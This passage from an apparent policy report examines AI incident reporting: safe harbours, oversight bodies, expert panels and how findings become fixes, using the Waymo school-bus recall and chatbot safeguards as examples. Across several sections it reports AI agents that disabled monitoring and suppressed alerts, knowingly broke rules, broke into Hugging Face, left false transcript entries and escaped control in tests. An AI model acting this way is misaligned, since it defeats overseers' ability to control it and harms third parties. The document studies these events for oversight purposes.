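Voluntary reporting can pick up events that legislators did not foresee. However, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary schemes in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It makes sense to require reports of severe events and invite reports of everything else, as aviation does.

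### Whose names the body knows

In an anonymous system, nobody but the reporter knows who made the report, while in a confidential one the receiving body knows but does not tell others. ASRS reports start as confidential, so that analysts can phone the pilot, and become anonymous once the analysts return the slip identifying the pilot. If a system is anonymous from the start, analysts cannot phone the reporter, so they often cannot investigate further.

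How far an AI reporting system should protect a reporter's identity depends on who is reporting. A company that files a compulsory report has to be identifiable so that the regulator can check whether it has complied. An engineer who reports that colleagues dismissed an alarm has more to fear from an employer than from the state, and so needs confidentiality. Even that may not be enough, because a report about OpenAI's response to the alarm of 27 June could have come from only a few people. The receiving body would have to delay releasing such details, or make them less specific, when it passed the report on.

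### What happens after a report

A monitoring body that only shares what it learns keeps the trust of the people who report to it, but it depends on others to act. If it can also audit and fine, it can force changes, but people report less to it. US aviation avoids this trade-off by splitting the work between two agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to order them.

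Reports also have to pass between levels of government. American pesticide reporting has five levels, and Wei and Heim explain that lower levels in such systems can filter out cases of purely local interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it can join the international one. An international body for AI would have trouble gathering reports if few of its members collected them at home.

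### Safe harbour, with California's lawsuit as a test

A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk companies take when they report candidly. Fear of that risk affects what people report. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept the report out of court. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that firms expecting a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, so investigators would have less evidence even if the firm did report.

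But the public has a claim to accountability. People harmed by a company's carelessness want compensation, and voters want someone held responsible. A protection broad enough to satisfy the company's lawyers could deny both groups what they want.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint describes OpenAI's safety promises as deceptive and its conduct as a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

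Some of the state's material comes from OpenAI. Bonta cites its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. The state would have had less to quote from a competitor that had published neither. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

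Another allegation, if true, would instead mean that OpenAI published too little. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

Whether a safe harbour would have changed the case depends on its design:

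- *Immunity for everything a company reports.* OpenAI could have protected itself from a lawsuit over the attack simply by reporting it. This would give companies a strong reason to report and a weaker one to prevent the next attack.
- *A bar on using the report as evidence.* The state could not have quoted a protected report, but it could still have used the underlying facts if it obtained them another way. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, so the case would probably have gone ahead, though more slowly. The NTSB's conclusions have similar protection.
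- *A waiver of penalties on aviation's terms.* The attack would not have qualified, because it harmed another company and the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings. Some of the other incidents might have, if they were unintended, harmless and promptly reported.

The second and third could work together. The public would give up little, because people could still sue over serious harm, and companies could more safely report the small failures that other developers could learn from. Neither should cover what a company tells its customers, because a company should not be able to excuse a misleading safety promise by filing a candid report elsewhere.

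How much this would reassure companies is less certain. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court might count differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants binding orders and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and those probably worry the company's lawyers more. A safe harbour that waived only fines would leave companies exposed to both.

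GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which seems wise given how little anyone knows about their effects on AI companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, proposes combining protection from liability with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without the sanctions, a company could understate an incident and still be protected.

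### Four proposals

The main proposals address different gaps, which becomes clear when one applies them to the pharmacy case and the Hugging Face attack.

Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, want mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting under one federal framework. A central authority would set minimum requirements for all reports, and each agency would adapt them to its own field. The poison-helpline nurse could file a citizen report about the chatbot, and OpenAI would have to report the attack if the rules covered it. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents to find their root causes. This is the most complete of the four designs, but it needs the most new legislation and funding.

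GovAI's plan is narrower and would mostly extend existing laws. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation of a serious incident, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Its brief recommends requiring both. It also recommends requiring developers to plan repairs, with follow-up to make sure they carry them out. An investigator appointed under such a law could have examined OpenAI's missed warnings, which were mostly outside METR's remit. The plan would not help the nurse, because it concerns frontier developers.

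The approach of the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, would cover the pharmacy chain. Matias and Zhang object that New York's RAISE Act selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, which are poor indicators of what an agent built on a model can do. They would look at how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has, and would collect reports from the whole supply chain. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. This is a problem for a body that has to read millions of words of transcripts and, like METR, would probably use a model to help. The plan's drawback is that many businesses would have to report, so Matias and Zhang want infrastructure that makes reporting cheap.

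Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts in September and said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, through which national authorities coordinate their oversight of banks and markets. The comparison fits Solomon's description poorly, because the Financial Stability Board makes recommendations that do not bind its members and does not inspect banks itself. A board that tested models would need laboratories, access to unreleased systems and staff who could keep secrets.

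Evaluation before release would also have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the board would need a role in internal testing too.

Politics is another obstacle. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that twenty countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations in September, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it. Without the United States, where most frontier developers are based, a board could test few of the most important models unless the companies volunteered. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises supports the board. But *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon was still saying that something needed to be set up very quickly.

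### The bodies that exist now

No existing body combines independence, technical skill and legal power.

| Body | Whom it answers to | Who pays | Power over developers | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | the European Commission, of which it is part | the EU | can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines | no routine publication of incident reports |
| CAISSI | NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce | the federal government | none; it relies on agreements | publishes findings selectively |
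| UK AI Security Institute | the UK's technology ministry | the UK government | none; it relies on agreements | publishes findings selectively |
| Offices in California, New York and Illinois | their state governments | set by each state | receive compulsory reports; the states can seek penalties | yearly reports in California and New York |
| Auditors under the White House accord | the companies that hire them | those companies | whatever the contract allows | unclear |

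The AI Office has the strongest powers but only a small evaluation unit. It also promotes AI innovation in Europe, which may conflict with punishing developers. CAISI and the UK institute have tested frontier models for years and have the technical experience that the AI Office needs, but they cannot compel anyone. Neither was set up to collect incident reports. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the lack of an incident reporting system a concerning gap in the UK's plans.

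California sends its reports to an emergency agency, which is better suited to handling disasters than to judging whether a model deceived its developer. New York has created a specialist office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the RAISE Act, but the office covers only frontier developers. Matias and Zhang doubt that the Act equips the state to deal with agents or openly published models.

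External auditors are the newest arrangement. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, to implement the accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could still gain access that no government institute has, because it would work inside the company under contract. How much the public benefits will depend on whether the auditor can publish unfavourable findings.

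### Capture, voluntary access and duplication

A monitoring body has been captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. This can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on the companies for expertise, hope to work for them later, or come to see problems as they do. The FAA's close cooperation with airlines helps it collect reports, but Wei and Heim warn that similarly close cooperation with AI companies could raise concerns about capture.

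The accord's auditors are particularly exposed to pressure from the companies they audit, because each company picks and pays its own. Only six companies have agreed to hire one, so an auditor that upsets a client has at most five other potential clients under the accord. IAPS suggests that regulators approve the auditors. A government could go further by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself, so that no company could dismiss one for an unwelcome finding. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. These standards should also apply to public officials and academic investigators.

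Voluntary access creates a milder form of the same problem. An institute that needs a developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the last one. The obvious remedy is a legal right of access, which already exists in Europe. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI as "security-critical", like civilian nuclear power and aviation, and make an incident regime for national security threats compulsory. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting" (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

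A company that is legally required to cooperate may hand over only what the law demands. OpenAI gave METR a better sample of transcripts after METR explained what was wrong with the first one, while an official with a subpoena might have had to argue about it for months. A monitoring body could normally rely on informal cooperation and use its legal powers when that fails.

Duplicate reporting is already a problem in cybersecurity, where 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them overlapping. The same problem is developing in AI. Besides California's lawsuit and the EU's questions, a coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Engineers who answer the same question for several authorities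 have less time to fix the fault.

A shared form and a single point of contact would remove most of this burden. The company would report once, and the receiving office would forward the report to every agency entitled to see it. Merging the agencies would be riskier, because a second agency can notice what the first overlooked. For example, California officials saw no duty to report the attack under the state's AI law, but the attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

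## How do findings reach the public and those who decide?

A minister who wants to know whether AI is making fraud worse has no time to read 1,600 incident reports and the research on deepfakes. Expert panels read this material and publish assessments of what the evidence supports. The best known assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The United Nations and the European Union have since set up their own panels.

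### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it and is ultimately responsible for its contents. More than 30 people from universities, research institutes and policy groups write it. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

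Governments don't control the text, but they nominate the members of an advisory panel that comments on a full draft after outside specialists have reviewed earlier versions. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also comment. Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own products, but they also have an interest in softer wording, so it matters that the writers decide which comments to accept. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated an adviser, including China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

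Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they aim to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

They handle this mainly by stating what kind of evidence supports each claim. On manipulation, for example, they cite an experiment with 25,982 participants in which AI-written text on policy issues shifted people's agreement by 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for human-written text. But only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. They conclude that real-world use of AI to influence people is documented but not yet widespread, a much milder conclusion than the experiments alone would suggest. For the years to 2030, which can't be observed yet, they use forecasts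 and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress.

Their evidence on harm that has already happened is uneven. For sexual deepfakes, they have a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% reported that someone had made such images of them. For AI-enabled fraud and blackmail, they mostly have incident databases, partly because embarrassed victims don't report it. They find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI in cyberattacks, but can't tell whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall.

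They also print a chart from the OECD's monitor in which incidents involving AI-generated content climb steeply from 2021. A caveat that systematic data is limited appears nearby, but people are more likely to copy the chart than the caveat. The chart partly measures how much journalists write about deepfakes.

An annual report also ages quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and states that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. That was out of date by July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

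### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel writes annual reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and shorter briefs on new issues. Its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. UN staff support the work but do not review or approve the findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

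Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so its agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* would be weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups with separate leaders.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven domains, which include security, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel warns, much as Bengio and colleagues do, that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed.

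The wording of such a report can matter as much as its evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the preliminary report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio argues that this definition undermines the report's own finding that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. The objection has some force for the Hugging Face attack, because an account that mentions only what the agents did would leave out the staff who let the test continue after an alarm.

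The panel's first thematic brief, on that attack, came out on 21 September, about two months after Hugging Face announced the break-in. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel sees neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It is more concerned about training, because it believes today's methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, disobey safety instructions they understand and cover up what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

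METR's investigation of the attack confirmed that agents knowingly broke the rules, but it found few signs that they were trying to deceive people. The attack therefore gives less support to the brief's concern about hidden actions, though the wider research the brief draws on may justify it. Someone who read only the panel's press release, which describes traditional safeguarding as "unravelling", would probably get a bleaker picture than someone who read METR's findings.

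The panel also has to satisfy both scientists and governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. It warns that scientific bodies that fail to keep this balance lose their authority.

### The EU panel and its formal alerts

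The EU's scientific panel is the only one of the three with a formal way to raise concerns with a regulator. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reports that the European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts for two-year terms. They advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and can send it a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

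Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It has to describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission can then decide whether to demand information or evaluate the model.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, reports that after a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't mention an alert, which would be a more formal step. An alert would have added little here, because the Office was already investigating. It would be more useful for a risk that the Office had overlooked or was reluctant to pursue.

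The Office also passes findings to governments and other advisers. Uuk reports that in November the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents civil society and business. Member states received a review of technological developments two days later.

### How the public learned of the incidents of 2026

None of these panels was the first to report an incident. The public pieced together the events of 2026 from several kinds of sources, each of which had something the others lacked.

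| Source | Example | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July | the fact of the attack, five days before OpenAI named its own agents as the attackers |
| The developer | OpenAI's technical report; Anthropic's report on its model's visa applications | internal records, including earlier alarms |
| Independent researchers | METR's investigation | the agents' likely motive, and false entries in the transcripts |
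| The press | *The Wall Street Journal*'s questions to Google about Gemini | a public disclosure that Google had not made for nearly two months |
| A public authority | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | an allegation of more than 80 incidents, only 27 of them public |

GovAI also lists government testers among those who revealed incidents. The public reporting channels created by law contributed little because most reports to regulators stay confidential.

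Who first reports an incident depends largely on who notices it. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers. The US State Department apparently did not realise that an AI model had filed 20 visa applications, so the public would probably never have heard of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them. Incidents are hardest to learn about when the victim does not notice them and the developer does not report them, and nobody can count these incidents from public sources.

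### Does the information change beliefs or decisions?

Experiments suggest that warning labels are only partly effective at informing the public. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that participants correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%, which still left them wrong almost four times out of five. Labelling text as AI-generated has not proved effective at making it less persuasive, and there is little evidence that teaching people about AI protects them.

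Facts can change minds under better conditions. When 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system, their belief fell by 16.5 percentage points after three exchanges, and the effect was still there two months later. The system could answer each person's own arguments, which a report can't do. The human-written policy text that moved readers by 8 points is a closer comparison to a report, but it was meant to persuade, so a balanced assessment might well move people less.

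These experiments tested labels and arguments, not public assessments of AI risk. Researchers could test an assessment's effect by giving it to a random half of a group of officials and later comparing the two halves' estimates and decisions.

The evidence that findings reach decision-makers comes from cases where someone can trace a finding to its use. The EU panel's questions went into formal requests to two companies. California's attorney general quoted OpenAI's disclosures in the lawsuit. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to seek global rules, according to a *Financial Times* article that Uuk summarises. In each case the information shaped what officials asked or argued, though they might have acted without it.

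The UN brief reached a prominent audience within days. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio told the Council that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks, and that he called for frontier AI to be licensed. Licensing is a policy proposal, which the panel's own reports are not allowed to make, so listeners would have had to separate Bengio's recommendations from the panel's findings.

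Elections are even harder to interpret. The same *Financial Times* article reports that Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November partly because of what voter surveys identified as concerns about AI and data centres. Some of those voters may have been worried about a nearby data centre without ever having heard of rogue agents.

### What practitioners want to know

Mengesha and colleagues asked people who work on AI risk what information they need. Between January and April 2026 they consulted 42 people, 31 in video interviews and 11 in writing. Then 44 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 29 had also been consulted earlier, so 57 people took part in total. The participants came from banks, consultancies, universities, government, campaign groups and other organisations.

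Many people said they relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In financial services, some compliance teams depended on news links that colleagues passed around. Besides the trend estimates the researchers were offering, people most often asked for more incident data that they could filter and sort for their own purposes. Government staff thought that even a minimum figure for a harm would help with risk assessments. A bank could use trends to justify spending on security, and campaigners could use them to persuade the few officials able to act. Some people who test models or study future threats had less use for incident trends, because they base their priorities on what models can do.

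In the questionnaire, 40 of the 44 rated better methods for tracking changes over time as needed or greatly needed. The researchers told them that answering one monitoring question takes one or two hours, and 35 said they would have time to do it. Even more, 42, would use results from somebody else's dashboard if they could trust them. Trust would require:

- a transparent method that others can reproduce
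- clear rules for what counts
- open acknowledgement of reporting bias and missing data
- consistency over time

Mengesha and colleagues write that respondents had particular difficulty knowing which risks are increasing. But the scale, as published, runs from 1 for "very hard" to 5 for "very easy", and 23 of the 44 respondents chose 4 or 5, which would mean that most found it easy. The labels are probably reversed, but even then only about half would have found it hard.

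The sample was not random, and people who agree to discuss incident monitoring probably care about it more than their colleagues do. They also gave their ratings to the people running the project, which tends to produce polite answers. Nobody from healthcare or the media answered the questionnaire. The results are a good guide to what interested specialists want, but they don't show that 95% of the profession would use a dashboard or that using one would improve decisions.

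### The risks of raising awareness

Publicity can distort the evidence that assessors rely on. If a panel warns about deepfakes, journalists write more about them, the news-based databases grow, and the next assessment shows a steeper rise in reported cases. Assessors can counter this by also using sources that don't depend on the news, such as the ten-country survey. Separating harm from exposure, as Mengesha and colleagues do, helps for the same reason.

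False alarms are partly unavoidable. Suppose the EU's panel sent an alert whenever it put the chance of a serious risk at 10%. Even if its judgement were perfect, nine out of ten alerts would be false alarms, and officials might start to ignore them. With a higher threshold, the panel would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. If it stated the estimated chance in each alert and later published what happened, officials could judge it on its whole record. Bengio and colleagues take the simpler precaution of warning readers that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely or severe, or that it calls for new policy.

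Readers can also tire of repeated warnings, especially in an annual report, where most of the risks are the same as last year's. The *International AI Safety Report* starts with a list of what has changed since the previous edition, and its sections on individual risks have their own updates, so readers who remember the last edition can skip to what is new.

Dramatic risks can also draw attention away from slow ones. The UN's preliminary report covered education, culture and child safety, but The Express Tribune (2026) ran a Reuters story on it under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The panel then chose a dramatic break-in for its first brief. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered.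 Bengio and colleagues expect the UN panel and others to cover these broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable only if governments read both the safety report and the work on broader concerns.

The 2026 edition covers one slow harm in its section on human autonomy, which reports that a small share of the tens of millions of people who use AI companions show signs of growing loneliness and reduced social contact. In November the EU's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for its own advice.

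## How does a finding become a mitigation?

A finding reduces harm only when someone with the power to change a product, a rule or a law acts on it. In the invented pharmacy case, the chain could change the chatbot's instructions within days. Only the AI company could alter the underlying model, and only a legislature could require clearer labels on syrup bottles.

### Six levels of action

| Level | Who decides | Rough speed | In the pharmacy case |
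|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | the developer or deployer | hours or days | switch off all answers about children's doses |
| Product redesign | the developer or deployer | weeks or months | make the chatbot ask which bottle the parent has |
| New tests | the developer, deployer or a testing institute | weeks or months | add questions about both strengths |
| Company release rules | senior managers | months | allow no new medicine on the list without a fresh test |
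| Standards | standards bodies and industry groups | a year or more | agree on a common test for medicine chatbots |
| Law | legislators and regulators | often years | require clearer labels on double-strength syrup |

The slower levels can protect more people. Switching off the chatbot protects one chain's customers, while a standard could protect the customers of every pharmacy that follows it. A quick correction also gives people time to design a better one.

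*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early account of the quickest level. A developer that controls access to its model can block particular users, limit how often people use it, remove or filter a capability, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Returning to an earlier version can also work if an update introduced the fault. An earlier version would not have helped the pharmacy, because the change was in the product list, not the chatbot.

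In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company lets customers send its model many more requests per hour, and criminals use the extra capacity to run teams of agents. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It can do this quickly because it decided beforehand who may impose a restriction and which customers could not cope with one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore put preparation first, before monitoring, correction, and follow-up. Their approach doesn't work for models that people have downloaded.

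### Matching the measure to the finding

Growth in exposure and growth in the harm rate call for different measures. Take an invented chatbot that advises tenants. Last year it held 1 million conversations, and 100 tenants lost money because of its mistakes. This year could go in several directions:

| This year | Conversations | Losses | Losses per 10,000 | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
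| Exposure grew | 3 million | 300 | 1 | limits on access or on risky uses |
| The harm rate grew | 1 million | 300 | 3 | whatever changed in the product or its use |
| Harm became concentrated | 500,000 | 100 | 2 | the people who still suffer losses |

If the harm rate has tripled, the company should find out what changed, perhaps an update or a new group of customers with harder questions. Restricting the number of users would leave the fault in place for everyone who remained. If the losses are concentrated in one group, the company needs to break them down by user to identify it. If 80 of the 100 tenants had written in a second language, the company could send second-language conversations to a human adviser and leave the rest of the service unchanged.

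Growth in exposure is the hardest of these to respond to, because most of the extra conversations are probably useful. Capping the service at 1 million conversations would prevent 200 losses but block 2 million conversations, while halving the error rate would prevent 150 losses without blocking any. Limiting access makes most sense when the harm is severe or when nobody yet knows how to reduce the rate.

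When exposure and the harm rate both fall, Mengesha and colleagues suggest taking whatever measure preceded the improvement and applying it to related problems. That is sensible if the measure takes little effort, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the measure caused the improvement.

### Automated driving, from crash report to recall

Automated driving in the United States has the most complete chain from incident to remedy. One regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects the crash reports, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls.

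Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered certain companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current terms. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated cars, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Most lesser crashes involving these cars go into a monthly report. The deadline starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including the news, even if it has not verified the facts.

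These reports can lead directly to an investigation. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 January because of a report filed under the crash order, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

However, the order does not cover incidents in which a car illegally passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody. Some commenters wanted it to cover near misses, but NHTSA declined because of the extra work for companies. NHTSA learned about Waymo's school-bus problem from the media instead.

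| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do |
| 22 September | First known case of a car passing a stopped school bus because of the change |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a defect inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
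| 3 December | NHTSA demands detailed data |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of whether the recall worked |

When NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo, it had a single media report of one of the company's cars driving around a school bus in Atlanta as students got off. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concluded from this mileage, and from discussions with Waymo, that other such incidents had probably already happened. That was correct, as Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

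Counting incidents per mile works well for crashes in general but is crude for this fault, because a car can drive many miles without encountering a school bus. So NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of each incident and for the date and reason for every relevant software change. Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it failed to answer fully.

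Waymo's engineers noticed in October that violations had become more frequent, and traced them to the August software, which used a new prediction method. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, describes a fix that prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the road. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

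The school district had instead asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so. The violations had increased after a software change, so correcting the software was the right lasting remedy. Pausing for a few hours each school day would still have been a reasonable precaution until someone had checked the correction.

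Waymo's recall did not require any car to go to a garage. The company owned the whole fleet and had finished updating it 23 days before filing the recall. The filing was still useful because it put the cause, the dates and the remedy on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific claim to check.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right, a car that is safer than a human driver overall can still have a fault worth fixing. A software fault is also easier to correct than a human habit, because one update reaches every car.

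*The check afterwards.* On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers made the same mistake. The board has not yet determined a probable cause. The preliminary facts suggest that the assistant's answer led to the failure, which the recall filing does not mention as a cause.

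In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished its update. That is a bad sign for a fix meant to end the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect, because the period after the update was much longer. Waymo finished the update about nine weeks after the wide release of the faulty software, and NHTSA opened the query about 50 weeks later. At two million miles a week, that is 18 million miles before the fix and 100 million after. If there had been 40 incidents before and 60 after, the rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6 per million miles, even though most of the incidents followed the fix.

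Those incident numbers are invented because the real total is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March. This is encouraging but weak evidence, partly because schools close for the summer and not every violation leads to a citation. Waymo's recall filing listed 12 citations across all its cities, fewer than the violations Austin alone documented.

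Waymo's other recalls show how limits on use can protect people until a redesign is ready. After a fault that let cars drive into standing water, Waymo restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while the final remedy was still under development (NHTSA, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed freeway construction zones, again with interim limits, according to a notice from NHTSA (2026). One of two recalls in November, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, also concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Days earlier, California's motor vehicle department had barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.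 A regulator that doubts a company's own limits can therefore impose stricter ones without waiting for the remedy.

### What led to changes in chatbots

No regulator collects reports of chatbot harm the way NHTSA collects crash reports, so action has come mainly in response to lawsuits, journalism and official inquiries.

In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new safeguards that week. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week later and introduced them at the end of September. Also that month, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. In October California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI announced that it would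 end open-ended chats for users under 18.

The order of these events suggests that outside pressure worked. The evidence is strongest for Character.AI's ban, because the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement. Even so, nobody outside the company knows how much these mattered compared with the lawsuits or the cost of better safeguards.

ChatGPT's results on OpenAI's self-harm tests improved sharply when a new default model arrived in early August 2025. The Raine family sued on 26 August, so their lawsuit can't have caused that improvement. It may have contributed to the parental controls and to the further improvement in October, but OpenAI had already been working on its models' responses to people in distress and might have made some of these changes anyway.

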